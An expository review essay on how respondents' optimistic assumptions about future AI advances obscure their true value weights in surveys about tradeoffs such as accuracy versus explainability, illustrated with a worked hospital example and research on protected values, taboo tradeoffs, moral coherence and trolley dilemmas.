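# Optimistic technical assumptions in lay judgments about AI tradeoffs

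## How an assumed advance hides what a person values

Laypeople are increasingly asked which value an AI system should put first when two conflict. For example, should a medical system be as accurate as possible if nobody can then explain its verdicts? Some respondents assume that the technology will improve until nobody has to choose. Their answers can be sensible, but they no longer show what the respondents would give up, which is what the question was meant to reveal.

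Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people care about and how much. It may be an opinion poll or a choice experiment, in which respondents repeatedly choose between options that differ on a list of features. It may also be a citizens' jury, in which a small group that mirrors the public hears evidence for several days and then gives a judgment. A tradeoff means that getting more of one valued thing requires accepting less of another. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word similarly for automated decisions, to describe cases where a technique that protects one desirable property of a system harms another.

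### What the questions ask people to give up

One of the best-known conflicts is between accuracy and explanation. Deep learning systems, which learn complicated patterns from large amounts of data, often predict best but give little insight into how they reached a result. A decision tree is a chain of simple rules that a person can follow, but it misses many of those patterns. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 participants to choose between the two kinds of system on behalf of an organisation. Participants leaned further towards performance in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. Job seekers face the same conflict. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 of them choose between hypothetical screening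 systems. Cutting the share of qualified applicants that a system wrongly rejects from 30% to 10% raised the probability of choosing it by 0.285, while adding a meaningful explanation raised it by 0.128. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues had earlier found a similar ordering across seven studies with 2,475 people, in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

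Privacy conflicts with performance because methods that protect the personal records behind a system can make its decisions less accurate. In an Australian choice experiment, *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, people eligible for screening chose ten times between two imaginary programmes that could differ in accuracy, privacy and four other features. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 such studies. Effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the 30 medical applications they covered, while privacy ranked last in five of the studies.

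The third conflict, speed of release against safety, appears mostly in polls. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup poll in which 80% of US adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slows AI development. Nine percent preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters favored stricter regulation after hearing that it might mean losing the American lead.

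The words "even if" matter here because they specify what would be given up, which many polls don't do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which respondents rated government priorities one at a time. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called human control of AI extremely or very important, and about half said the same of technological innovation. Respondents could give both the top rating, so the ratings show what people care about but not what they would sacrifice for it.

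But respondents may not believe a tradeoff is real even when the question states it. Someone who expects safety testing to become so quick that rules cause no delay can be among Gallup's 80% without believing they are giving anything up.

### Stated facts and the possibility frontier

Pollsters and researchers try to hold such beliefs fixed with a stipulation, a fact they ask respondents to take as given. The error rates in the hiring experiment are stipulations. This approach separates facts from values, a division of labour older than the present interest in AI. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two public value forums on long-term energy policy in West Germany, which tested whether laypeople could supply the values and experts the facts. A stipulation supplies the facts in the question, so differences between the answers should come from values alone.

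In a tradeoff question, experts have to describe the possibility frontier, which is the set of best combinations of two valued things that can be had at a given time. If the two things are accuracy and explanation, a decision tree sits near the explanation end of the frontier and a deep learning system near the accuracy end. The frontier can move as researchers build methods that explain the output of complex systems after the fact, since each success adds a combination that was not available before. Hunsicker and colleagues accordingly hold that the tradeoff depends on such things as the domain and the resources available, and treat it as neither fixed nor illusory. They also note that the explanation methods themselves need validation and do not fully remove the tradeoff.

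An assumed technical advance is a respondent's belief, not given in the question, that technology will improve enough to remove or shrink the tradeoff. The respondent then chooses among the options they expect future technology to allow, rather than the options in the question, which are limited by today's technology.

### One vote from opposite priorities

A small invented example shows how much this can matter. A hospital has to choose between two diagnostic systems. System A is right in 75% of cases and explains every result in full, so it scores 0.75 on accuracy and 1 on explanation. System C is right in 95% of cases and explains nothing: 0.95 and 0. (Citizens' juries in the UK weighed a similar choice, the subject of *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.)

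A value weight is the share of importance, from 0 to 1, that a person gives one value against another. Write w for the weight on accuracy; explanation then gets the remainder, 1 − w. Suppose that a person judges each system by adding up its two scores, each multiplied by its weight:

A: 0.75w + 1(1 − w) = 1 − 0.25w

C: 0.95w + 0(1 − w) = 0.95w

The person prefers C when 0.95w is greater than 1 − 0.25w. Adding 0.25w to both sides gives 1.2w > 1, so w has to be above 0.83, which means accuracy counts at least five times as much as explanation. An analyst who takes a vote for C at face value will conclude that the voter has these lopsided priorities.

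Now let the same person expect that C will soon come with good explanations, worth 0.9 on the scale. Nothing else changes. The value of C becomes

C: 0.95w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 + 0.05w

and it beats A when 0.9 + 0.05w is greater than 1 − 0.25w, that is, when 0.3w > 0.1. Any w above 0.33 is enough. A voter for C may now care almost twice as much about explanation as about accuracy.

Suppose one voter, Marta, gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and accepts the tradeoff as the question describes it. Another voter, Owen, gives accuracy a weight of 0.4 and explanation 0.6, and he expects the technical advance.

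| Invented example | Marta (w = 0.9) | Owen (w = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 0.775 | 0.90 |
| Value of C as the question describes it | 0.855 | 0.38 |
| Value of C if its explanations reach 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.92 |

Marta votes for C because 0.855 is more than 0.775, and Owen votes for C because 0.92 is more than 0.90. They vote the same way even though their priorities are opposite. If Owen had answered the question as posed, he would have chosen A by a wide margin.

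Owen's result holds for every weight between 0.33 and 0.83, which is half of the scale. A person with any of these weights votes for A if they accept the stated facts and for C if they expect the advance. If the expected explanations reach 1, a person who expects the advance votes for C at any weight on accuracy above zero, since C then matches A on explanation and beats it on accuracy. That person sees no tradeoff, so their vote can't show how they would make one. A person who is unsure about the advance falls between these cases, and a general formula with probabilities can be used to calculate where.

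The exact thresholds should not be taken too seriously, because they depend on a scale where 0 means no explanation and 1 means a complete one. With a narrower range, the same choices would yield different weights. Zhang and colleagues warn of this problem in the medical experiments, where analysts usually compute a feature's relative importance by dividing the spread in value between its best and worst levels by the sum of those spreads for all features. In one study they reviewed, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% but diagnosis time only from 0 to 30 minutes, which may have made time look less important than it was. People also don't necessarily add up scores. Owen might instead require a minimum level of explanation and consider accuracy only after that was met. He would still reject C as described and accept it once he expected the explanations to arrive.

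"Distortion" here means an error in inferring a person's values from their answers. The person's forecast may still be correct. If C does come with good explanations within the year, Owen voted well by his own standards, but a report that he puts accuracy first is still wrong. Owen is harmed if the hospital buys C because of votes like his and the explanations never arrive, since he then has a system he values at 0.38 when he could have had one he values at 0.90.

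### An old problem in economics

Economists have long faced the same difficulty, because they usually infer what people want from what they choose. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that observed choices may fit many different combinations of preferences and expectations. His clearest example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence of a widespread taste for fairness.

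Manski imagines six types of proposer. Each is either selfish, caring only about the money they keep, or fair, caring equally about both players' payoffs, and each holds one of three beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept offers of various sizes. Two of the selfish types and two of the fair types offer an even split. For instance, a selfish proposer who thinks the chance of acceptance equals the share offered expects to keep (1 − s) × s of the money after offering the share s, and that product is largest when s is one half. Someone who sees only an even split therefore can't tell whether the proposer is selfish or fair, or which belief they hold. Manski proposes asking people directly for their expectations, as probabilities.

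Hypothetical questions have this problem too. Weber, in *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"*, points out that any scenario a researcher writes is bound to be incomplete, and that what respondents expect about the missing details may affect their preferences. One such detail is how good a system's explanations will be in two years.

A similar problem arises when AI systems are trained on human feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* discusses evaluators who watched videos of a robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to have grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. The paper proposes treating such approval as approval of the behaviour the evaluator believed had happened. Owen's vote should be read the same way, as an endorsement of a system C that explains itself.

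This shows that a hidden expectation can mislead, but there is little direct evidence of how often that happens in questions about AI. The hiring experiment comes close to providing some. Wang and colleagues expected that if applicants wanted a right of appeal mainly to correct mistakes, they would value it more in systems that made more mistakes. But the value they placed on it hardly changed with the error rate. One explanation Wang and colleagues leave open is that applicants took the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system performed better than the stated error rate. If so, some respondents had replaced the stipulated rate with a lower one of their own. But the experiment did not measure what error rate they had in mind, and doubts about whether appeals work would explain the result equally well.

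### Four things that look alike

Someone who votes for C and seems to ignore the tradeoff may not be like Owen, and even Owen could have good or bad reasons for his vote.

His forecast may be well founded. Perhaps he works in the field and knows that a version of C with usable explanations is already in trials. His belief is still an assumed technical advance, because the question did not supply it, and it hides how he weighs the tradeoff as much as an unfounded belief would. An analyst who wants to know what he would sacrifice has to ask him a different question, but has no reason to correct him.

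Wishful thinking is believing in the advance because one would like it to happen. In writing, it looks the same as a forecast, but the two differ in what supports the belief and whether bad news would change it. Unfounded optimism is not always wishful. Bosri and colleagues found that some participants assumed automated systems handle large amounts of data without error, which looks more like a misunderstanding of the technology than hope. Someone who misunderstands the technology may change their mind on learning the facts.

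Sometimes the respondent has spotted a real third option that the question left out. Suppose the hospital could already buy a system B that scores 0.92 on accuracy and 0.9 on explanation. Anyone with a weight between about 0.37 and 0.97 would want it, and a person who called the choice between A and C a false one would be right without assuming any technical advance. Polls show how much an omitted alternative can matter. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters asked US voters about banning a local data centre. With the ban worded identically, 57% supported it when the alternative was a centre under no AI-specific rules, and 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards. An extra option can also let people avoid the tradeoff. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read medical scans if the AI tool had proved more accurate than a human, and 81% chose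 a combination of the two. That arrangement is practical, but the answer reveals little about how much accuracy people would give up to keep a human involved.

Finally, a person may refuse to answer because the exchange itself seems wrong. Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences* separates tradeoffs that are merely difficult, where help with the decision may be useful, from those that are truly taboo, where the refusal must be respected. A questionnaire can easily miss such refusals. After a pilot, Bosri and colleagues removed the "no preference" answer from their scale, which encouraged participants to choose. Participants could still skip any question, but a blank doesn't show whether someone objected on principle to trading fairness for accuracy in prison sentences or was just tired of the survey.

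## Why people deny that a choice is needed

A respondent who thinks it wrong to trade one value for another can refuse to answer, or can decide that no trade is needed because people can have both. Psychologists have studied this kind of denial for decades, mostly with questions about forests, medicine and capital punishment. Their experiments help explain why someone might assume that a technical advance will remove a tradeoff, but they didn't ask about AI, so they can't show how often respondents make that assumption about it.

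### Belief overkill

The political scientist Robert Jervis called this pattern belief overkill in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). The psychologist Jonathan Baron quotes his example of a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Supporters tended to think that testing endangered people's health and brought little military advantage, while opponents usually took the opposite view of both. Jervis saw no reason why the two beliefs should go together. Fallout might make people ill even if the tests produced better weapons. Anyone who believed that would have had to decide how much illness to accept in exchange for security, but people on both sides held beliefs that let them avoid the decision.

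*Value Analysis of Political Behavior* (Baron, 2003) suggests that people dislike conflict among their beliefs and deceive themselves to remove it. Baron asked respondents about acts that benefit someone but that others may want to forbid. In one case, a young widow has a child by cloning her dying husband's cells. Respondents said whether they would ever allow each act, and how stopping it would affect the person who wanted to do it. Someone can consistently favour a ban and admit that the widow would be worse off, but people who would never allow the act rarely admitted this.

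| Act | All answers conceding that a ban would harm the person | The same, among people who would never allow the act |
|---|---|---|
| A mother gives her child a safe drug to improve school performance | 51% | 20% |
| A single, childless woman clones herself to have a child | 42% | 10% |
| A widow clones her husband | 51% | 16% |
| A man clones himself for cells that will prevent Alzheimer's disease | 61% | 15% |

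These figures fit belief overkill, but people's beliefs about consequences could also shape their moral views. Someone who sincerely thinks that cloning would harm the widow has a good reason to want it banned. In between 10% and 20% of the strictest answers, people conceded that a ban would do harm, so those with firm moral views don't always overlook it.

### Protected values

A protected value is one that a person says they would not give up for any benefit, however large. Such values make it hard to combine people's answers. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, imagine a survey that asks how much extra tax people would pay to save a forest. If one respondent gives the forest infinite value, the average is infinite whatever the others say. If another respondent gives infinite value to human life, the survey can't be used to decide how to divide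 money between forests and hospitals.

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that protected values come from rules about what a person may do, and so do not depend on the results. If so, people with a protected value would care little about quantity, and destroying a small forest would seem as bad to them as destroying a large one. They would feel bound by the rule even when someone else will do what it forbids anyway. They would also get angry at the thought of a tradeoff and deny, through wishful thinking, that it is necessary.

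The prediction about denial makes sense if a person has two absolute rules. A respondent to the hospital question might believe that nobody may let a patient die of an avoidable misdiagnosis, and also that nobody may treat a patient for reasons that no one can explain. Choosing either system then breaks a rule, because one is less accurate and no one can explain the other's diagnoses. A respondent who expects the accurate system to become explainable soon can keep both rules.

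Baron and Spranca looked for these properties in five studies. According to RAND's summary of *Protected Values*, each property correlated with resistance to tradeoffs, though the summary does not give the strength of the correlations. People who resisted tradeoffs more strongly were therefore also more inclined to deny that tradeoffs were needed. Refusing a tradeoff may lead people to deny that it is needed. But people who sincerely see no conflict would show the same pattern, because they have no reason to accept a loss.

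Later researchers found that some features of protected values depend on the method of questioning. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* found that protected values were associated with less sensitivity to quantity under one method and more under another. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that protected values led people to prefer action, whereas earlier studies had found prohibitions on acting. Denial of tradeoffs may be equally sensitive to the method.

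### Conflicts that people call avoidable

Baron and Leshner measured denial more directly in the fifth of their seven experiments. Fifty-two people imagined being president of the United States and having to agree budget deals with other politicians. They first judged cuts to ten programmes, including famine relief, enforcement of civil rights laws and the care of paintings in the National Gallery of Art. A programme counted as protected if the respondent gave any of several reasons for refusing to cut it, such as that the cut was immoral whatever the consequences or that it would lead down a slippery slope. Baron and Leshner made this definition looser than in the other experiments so that they would find enough conflicts.

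Respondents then saw 20 pairs of cuts, each involving two programmes they had protected or two they had not. They could say which programme they would cut, or that they would rather take something from both. They could also say that a cut would be morally wrong, or that "choices like this can always be avoided."

Twenty people gave answers too lopsided for a comparison. On average, the other 32 called the choice avoidable in 23% of pairs of protected programmes and 12% of the other pairs. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but the test was one-sided, meaning it counted only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value.

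The instructions described the cuts as part of "deals that you must make with other politicians," so respondents who called the choices avoidable were rejecting a stated fact. They may still have been right about real politics, where Baron and Leshner acknowledge such conflicts could be less common than others. The programmes also differed, with 71% of respondents protecting the enforcement of laws against painful fishing methods that kill dolphins and 43% protecting the paintings. If the programmes people protect are also easier for a president to spare, that would explain part of the gap.

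Most people did not deny the conflict. They gave one programme priority in 53% of the protected pairs and 57% of the unprotected pairs, and they preferred to cut some of both in 35% and 45% respectively. In 66% of the protected pairs, they called neither cut morally wrong. No one had to explain how a president could avoid the choice. Higher taxes or better bargaining would avoid it, so the result does not show that people were counting on new inventions.

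### How absolute the values are

If people really hold two absolute rules, they may be able to keep both only by denying that they have to choose between them. But Baron and Leshner's other experiments suggest that many such rules are less absolute than they sound.

In Experiment 1, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes from a manufacturer that uses child labour. In 57% of cases the students said that no benefit could justify the action. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would. They thought of one in 53% of those cases, but changed their answer in only about 10%.

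Experiment 2 gave 50 people a wider choice of answers. In 38% of cases, they still said they could not imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable. In only 7% did they say that they could imagine large enough benefits but that such situations do not happen in the real world, an answer that comes close to denying the tradeoff.

Experiment 3 combined the wider choice of answers with the request for counterexamples, and 44 people faced at least one such request. They found a counterexample for 34% of the values they had to reconsider. When they found one, they gave up protection for 40% of the values, compared with 5% when they did not. The overall share of protected values fell only from 57% to 54%, because people became stricter about some of the actions they had not been asked to reconsider.

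Experiment 4, which had 63 participants and a comparison group, provides the best evidence that the request itself makes a difference. Some participants looked for counterexamples to only half of the items. On those items, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34%, while on the other half it went from 46% to 47%. People evidently did not look for exceptions unless someone asked them to, so a facilitator might want to ask. Most of the exceptions they found exchanged like for like, such as some lives for more lives. Participants also became somewhat more willing to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one of the same kind.

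In Experiment 6, 49 people played a regulator deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach ache to the extinction of wild species, and their probabilities varied. Some people said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or not even then, which counted as a protected value. Yet in those cases they approved it 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and 7.5% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten. In cases without a protected value, the corresponding figures were 86% and 34%.

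Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held." Their Experiment 7, with 52 participants, varied both the amount of harm and its probability. People with protected values allowed a one-in-ten-million chance of a single instance of harm more than half the time. Baron and Leshner suggest that they may have treated so small a chance as zero. But they also became less willing to allow harm as the number of instances rose, which one would not expect if they were following an absolute rule.

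Each experiment had about 50 participants, more than half of them students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They still matter for interpreting a refusal to trade. A person who says that an AI system must always explain itself may accept a rare unexplained result if the benefit is large. If that person avoids the question by assuming that explanations will improve, a researcher will miss a willingness to trade that a different question could have revealed.

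The setting may also lead people to treat a value as absolute. In a later experiment, Baron found that protected values had less effect when people imagined being the government official solely responsible for the decision than when they imagined being a citizen answering an opinion survey. Most people asked about AI are in the citizen's position.

### Exchanges that people find shameful

People may also avoid a tradeoff because they would be ashamed to consider it. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) describes sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important. A routine tradeoff involves only ordinary goods, as when someone pays a cleaner. A taboo tradeoff sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money. In a tragic tradeoff, two sacred values conflict, as when a doctor can save only one of two children.

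In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, who manages care at a hospital. In the taboo version, he could spend a million dollars to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend it on other things such as equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, Johnny and another boy both needed the only available liver. Participants also read either that Robert decided quickly and easily or that he found the decision hard and thought about it for a long time. They then rated him and his decision, and the researchers combined some of the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

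Participants gave Robert an average outrage score of 5.41 when he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. Even when he saved Johnny, the score was higher if he decided after long thought (3.43) than if he decided at once (1.51). When he had to choose between the two boys, long thought instead lowered the score from 4.37 to 3.18.

A survey respondent who expects this kind of blame has a reason not to be seen weighing a life against money. Saying that technology will soon make the choice unnecessary is a respectable way to avoid doing so. This goes beyond the experiment, though, because Tetlock and colleagues measured reactions to Robert and did not ask whether anyone thought the hospital could avoid the choice.

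What counts as taboo also varies between groups. In another of the experiments, student activists judged whether people should be free to buy and sell things like votes, body organs and adoption rights. These exchanges outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered libertarians. According to *What's bad is easy*, people typically treat a tradeoff as taboo when asked to express something like freedom in an unfamiliar unit like dollars.

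Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once someone presents it as routine or tragic. People might therefore answer differently about protecting patients' records depending on what that protection is weighed against. Weighing it against a hospital's savings would make the tradeoff taboo for many people, while weighing it against cancers that a less accurate system would miss might make it tragic. Respondents may be readier to face the tragic version, and so have less need to deny that a choice is needed.

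### When the right act also seems to work best

Moral coherence is the tendency to bring factual beliefs into line with moral judgments, so that the act judged right also seems to work best. Unlike a protected value, it does not require an absolute rule. Someone may think capital punishment is wrong but that large enough benefits could justify it, and still come to believe that it fails to deter crime.

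In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) surveyed more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education in high schools. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, explains how the survey worked. Participants first judged whether each policy was right or wrong regardless of its consequences, such as whether capital punishment is wrong even if it prevents violent crime. They then answered factual questions, such as how well capital punishment deters crime and how likely the courts are to convict innocent people.

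On all four issues, the more wrong people thought a policy was in itself, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected from it. Few thought that the right policy required a sacrifice. Liu and Ditto found the same pattern with an invented dilemma, in which pushing a large man in front of a runaway trolley would save several others. People who thought it wrong to push him were also less likely to believe that his body would stop the trolley. This kind of disbelief can undermine any hypothetical question.

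These correlations could arise because factual beliefs shape moral views. A person may oppose capital punishment because they believe it doesn't deter crime, and participants may not have fully set consequences aside when instructed to. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which they tried to change only moral views. Participants reported their moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after reading an essay that argued the penalty was either right or wrong in itself. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit.

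The essays changed people's factual beliefs as well as their moral views. After the essay against capital punishment, readers thought it more likely that innocent people would be executed and less likely that the penalty would prevent crime. Readers of the essay in favour moved the other way. The essays contained no information about effects, so this is much better evidence that moral views can shape factual beliefs than the survey was. It isn't perfect, since some readers may have taken a one-sided essay as a hint about what the evidence showed. Liu and colleagues describe the direction of the shifts but not their size, so it is hard to say how much a moral view could distort an answer.

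Work on other subjects gives an idea of the size of the effect. In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, readers rated morally offensive research reports as less plausible than neutral ones, by about a third of a standard deviation. A difference that size would noticeably shift an average, but the ratings would overlap so much that an analyst could infer little about any one person.

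Liu and Ditto found this link between moral and factual beliefs among both liberals and conservatives. It was stronger among conservatives, but a commentary by the Cultural Cognition Project quotes their description of the difference as modest. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* reports that people who held strong convictions or thought themselves well informed were also more likely to cite facts in support of a moral position. Consultations that anyone can join probably attract more such people than a random sample would include, which is a reason to treat their results with caution.

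Some people may not see this as a mistake. Across the three studies in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs the evidence did not support, such as the belief that a friend is innocent. If a respondent feels they ought to have faith in a cure or an invention, an expert's forecast may not change their mind.

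### A test with values people already have

Liu and Ditto tried to give people new moral views. In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) tested whether reminding people of the moral views they already hold is enough to change their factual beliefs. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,863 Americans in January 2020 and registered their hypotheses in advance. For the key comparison, 760 of these people rated how likely six factual statements were to be true, such as that every country benefits economically from the free movement of labour. Beforehand, 385 of the 760 said how far they agreed with six related moral statements, such as that people should be free to migrate between countries.

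Contrary to two predictions by Barron and colleagues, the moral questions made no significant difference overall to the distribution of factual beliefs (p = 0.09), and they did not spread beliefs further apart on the issues where values differed most.

On a five-point scale, where higher scores meant beliefs more favourable to left-wing positions, the political left and right were 0.27 points apart without the moral questions and 0.47 points apart with them. With the questions, people on the left scored about 0.08 higher and people on the right about 0.12 lower, so the shifts largely cancelled out when the two groups were combined. Barron and colleagues had predicted this widening, but had not preregistered the regression they used to find it. The result still holds when they sort people by party or 2016 vote, using data the survey platform had collected separately, and the gap then widens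 by about 0.3 points.

This small effect from a weak prompt would not by itself convince someone who sees a tradeoff that none exists. But in a survey about AI, questions about values might likewise push respondents' technical beliefs apart before anyone measures them.

Barron and colleagues also tested whether money would change people's beliefs. Some participants knew as they answered that they would soon have to divide three dollars between themselves and each of several charities. They could have made it easier to keep the money by adopting beliefs that made the charity's cause seem less important, but on average they did not. So people do not seem to have simply adopted whatever beliefs suited them. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, propose a more social account, in which people attach moral significance to an issue and construct factual-sounding justifications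 for their moral view, and others then reinforce those beliefs. The finding that each side moved towards its own camp fits that account, although participants who shared a view had no contact during the experiment.

### From present facts to future technology

People who assume a technical advance are making a forecast, whereas most of the beliefs in these experiments are about how things are now. Moral coherence alone need not lead anyone to make such a forecast, because someone who thinks it wrong to act on unexplained verdicts could instead come to believe that the explainable system is already just as accurate.

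In the hospital example, that person would assume that system A has the 95% accuracy of system C. With w as the weight on accuracy, the value of A becomes 0.95w + 1(1 − w), or 1 − 0.05w, while C remains at 0.95w. A then wins at any weight below 1, so a vote for A shows almost nothing about w, whereas under the figures in the question it would show that w was below 0.83. Assuming instead that an advance will give C good explanations draws votes to C. An analyst who suspects that respondents are denying the tradeoff therefore can't tell which option gained votes from this without knowing what they believe about each system.

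People may find it especially easy to interpret forecasts in ways that suit them. Barron and colleagues chose factual statements without a clear scientific consensus, because people can more comfortably believe what they like when they don't expect anyone to prove them wrong. Many predictions about AI are similarly uncertain. However, a prediction with a date will eventually turn out right or wrong, and people who expect to find out may be more careful.

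The genetically engineered wheat and cloning cases involve new technology, but respondents judged whether to allow it and did not predict whether it would improve. A direct test could borrow the design of the death penalty experiment. Researchers would ask people how likely it is that, within five years, the most accurate medical systems will be able to explain their results. The participants would then read an essay that argues patients have a right to an explanation but makes no technical claims, and answer the question again. If their estimates rose more than those of people who read an unrelated essay, that would be evidence that a moral view can lead people to assume a technical advance.

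## Whether respondents accept the facts they are given

People can also answer a different question from the one asked, without any moral motive, because they don't believe the facts they are given. For example, a respondent who has used chatbots that explain themselves at length may disregard, without saying so, the claim that system C can't explain its diagnoses. Most of the evidence comes from imaginary accidents and from surveys about health and the environment. Only the studies of self-driving cars involve an AI technology, and their questions are about crashes.

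### Doubts about outcomes stated as certain

Psychologists often study moral judgment with sacrificial dilemmas, in which the only way to save several people is to harm someone else. In the best known, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, which Liu and Ditto used, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push the man. A common explanation is that harming someone with one's own hands provokes a stronger emotional reaction. But that explanation assumes people think pushing the man would work as well as diverting the trolley.

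Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, tested this assumption with two similar dilemmas. In the car dilemma, which resembles the switch case, the participant is driving a truck towards a car with five people inside, stopped near a cliff. The participant can hit the car or swerve into a passer-by. In the hostage dilemma, which resembles the footbridge case, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes a companion off a cliff.

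In the first experiment, 112 people each read one dilemma and said which action was morally better. They then made four estimates: how likely the five were to survive and the one to die if they killed the one, and how likely the five were to die and the one to survive if they did not. Killing the one seemed better to 82% of those who read the car dilemma and 47% of those who read the hostage dilemma. Readers of the car dilemma also thought the five were more likely to survive than readers of the hostage dilemma did. However, the text mentioned only the deaths, so participants may have thought it left open whether the others would survive.

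In the second experiment, with 401 people, Shou and Song stated all four outcomes outright, but the average estimates were still well below 100%. The approximate figures below are derived from their regression coefficients.

| Outcome stated as certain | Believed probability, car | Believed probability, hostage |
|---|---|---|
| The five survive if the participant kills the one | 74% | 40% |
| The one dies if the participant kills the one | 80% | 86% |
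| The five die if the participant does nothing | 74% | 68% |
| The one survives if the participant does nothing | 62% | 40% |

These beliefs correlated with people's choices. In the first experiment, the odds of choosing to kill the one were about 3.6 times as high for each standard deviation increase in how likely people thought the five were to survive. In the second, the difference between the dilemmas was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included the four beliefs (p = 0.099). It remained significant in the first, so doubts about the outcome probably explain only part of people's reluctance to push James.

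The expected number of survivors shows how large that part could be. For a participant with the average beliefs about the hostage dilemma, pushing James gives each of the five hostages a 0.40 chance of survival and James a 0.14 chance, or about 2.1 expected survivors. Doing nothing gives each hostage a 0.32 chance and James a 0.40 chance, or 2.0 expected survivors. In the car dilemma, the totals are 3.9 for turning the truck and 1.9 for doing nothing. Someone who cared only about the number of lives would turn the truck but have almost no reason to push James. A researcher who assumed that this person accepted the stated facts would conclude that they were following a rule against killing.

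Shou and Song concluded that almost all participants, including those who refused to kill, expected more value from killing one person than from doing nothing. This conclusion is doubtful because their printed formula subtracts the chance that the people in danger escape, although a count of survivors would add it. The subtraction makes doing nothing look much worse than it should.

People might also have adjusted their estimates to justify a choice they had already made. To test this, Shou and Song asked some participants for their estimates before they chose. Others could choose a third option in which nobody died, so they had little to justify. The estimates were similar in all these conditions, which makes after-the-fact justification less likely. But everyone had read the dilemma before estimating, so a first moral reaction could already have influenced their beliefs.

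Another, simpler explanation for the low figures in the hostage dilemma is that a gangster who makes such a demand might not keep his word. Some people may also avoid saying 100% about anything, which would lower the averages in both dilemmas but would not explain the gap between them.

### Dilemmas that people find unrealistic

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Revisiting External Validity* that trolley problems are a poor guide to ordinary moral judgment because people find them funny and far-fetched. When 84 students each read one version, 63% of those given the footbridge case found it at least a little funny, compared with 33% of those given the switch case. Another 223 people rated the realism of several scenarios on a seven-point scale. The footbridge case averaged 3.5 and the switch case 3.9, while short questions about abortion and gay marriage averaged 6.5 and 6.4.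 In class, students scoff at the idea that a man's body could stop a train, or ask whether the workers really have nowhere to go.

Researchers can ask participants whether they took a scenario seriously, but those who say yes may still doubt some of its facts. Bauman and colleagues describe experiments from 2009 in which Joshua Greene and others asked this and excluded participants who said they had been unable to, about 5% in one study and 12% in another. In two studies, doubts about whether the action would have the stated result still affected the remaining participants' choices. A consultation that asks people whether its questions were believable may likewise identify those who reject a scenario outright but miss those who doubt one fact in it.

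A question about which system a hospital should buy is much closer to ordinary life than a trolley problem, and few people would laugh at it. Respondents are more likely to doubt a particular figure, such as system C's 95% accuracy.

Answers to even unrealistic questions reveal something about how people will act. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), participants had to choose between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five other mice receive it, and they did not know that the shocks were fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. More recently, in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Dries Bostyn and colleagues reported two studies in which 794 people chose whether to let two people working with the experimenters receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices, although Bostyn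 calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) also found that people's answers to hypothetical trolley questions helped predict whether they would destroy one fellow participant's one-dollar bonus to save the bonuses of several others. The 301 people in the study had answered the trolley questions four to five years earlier.

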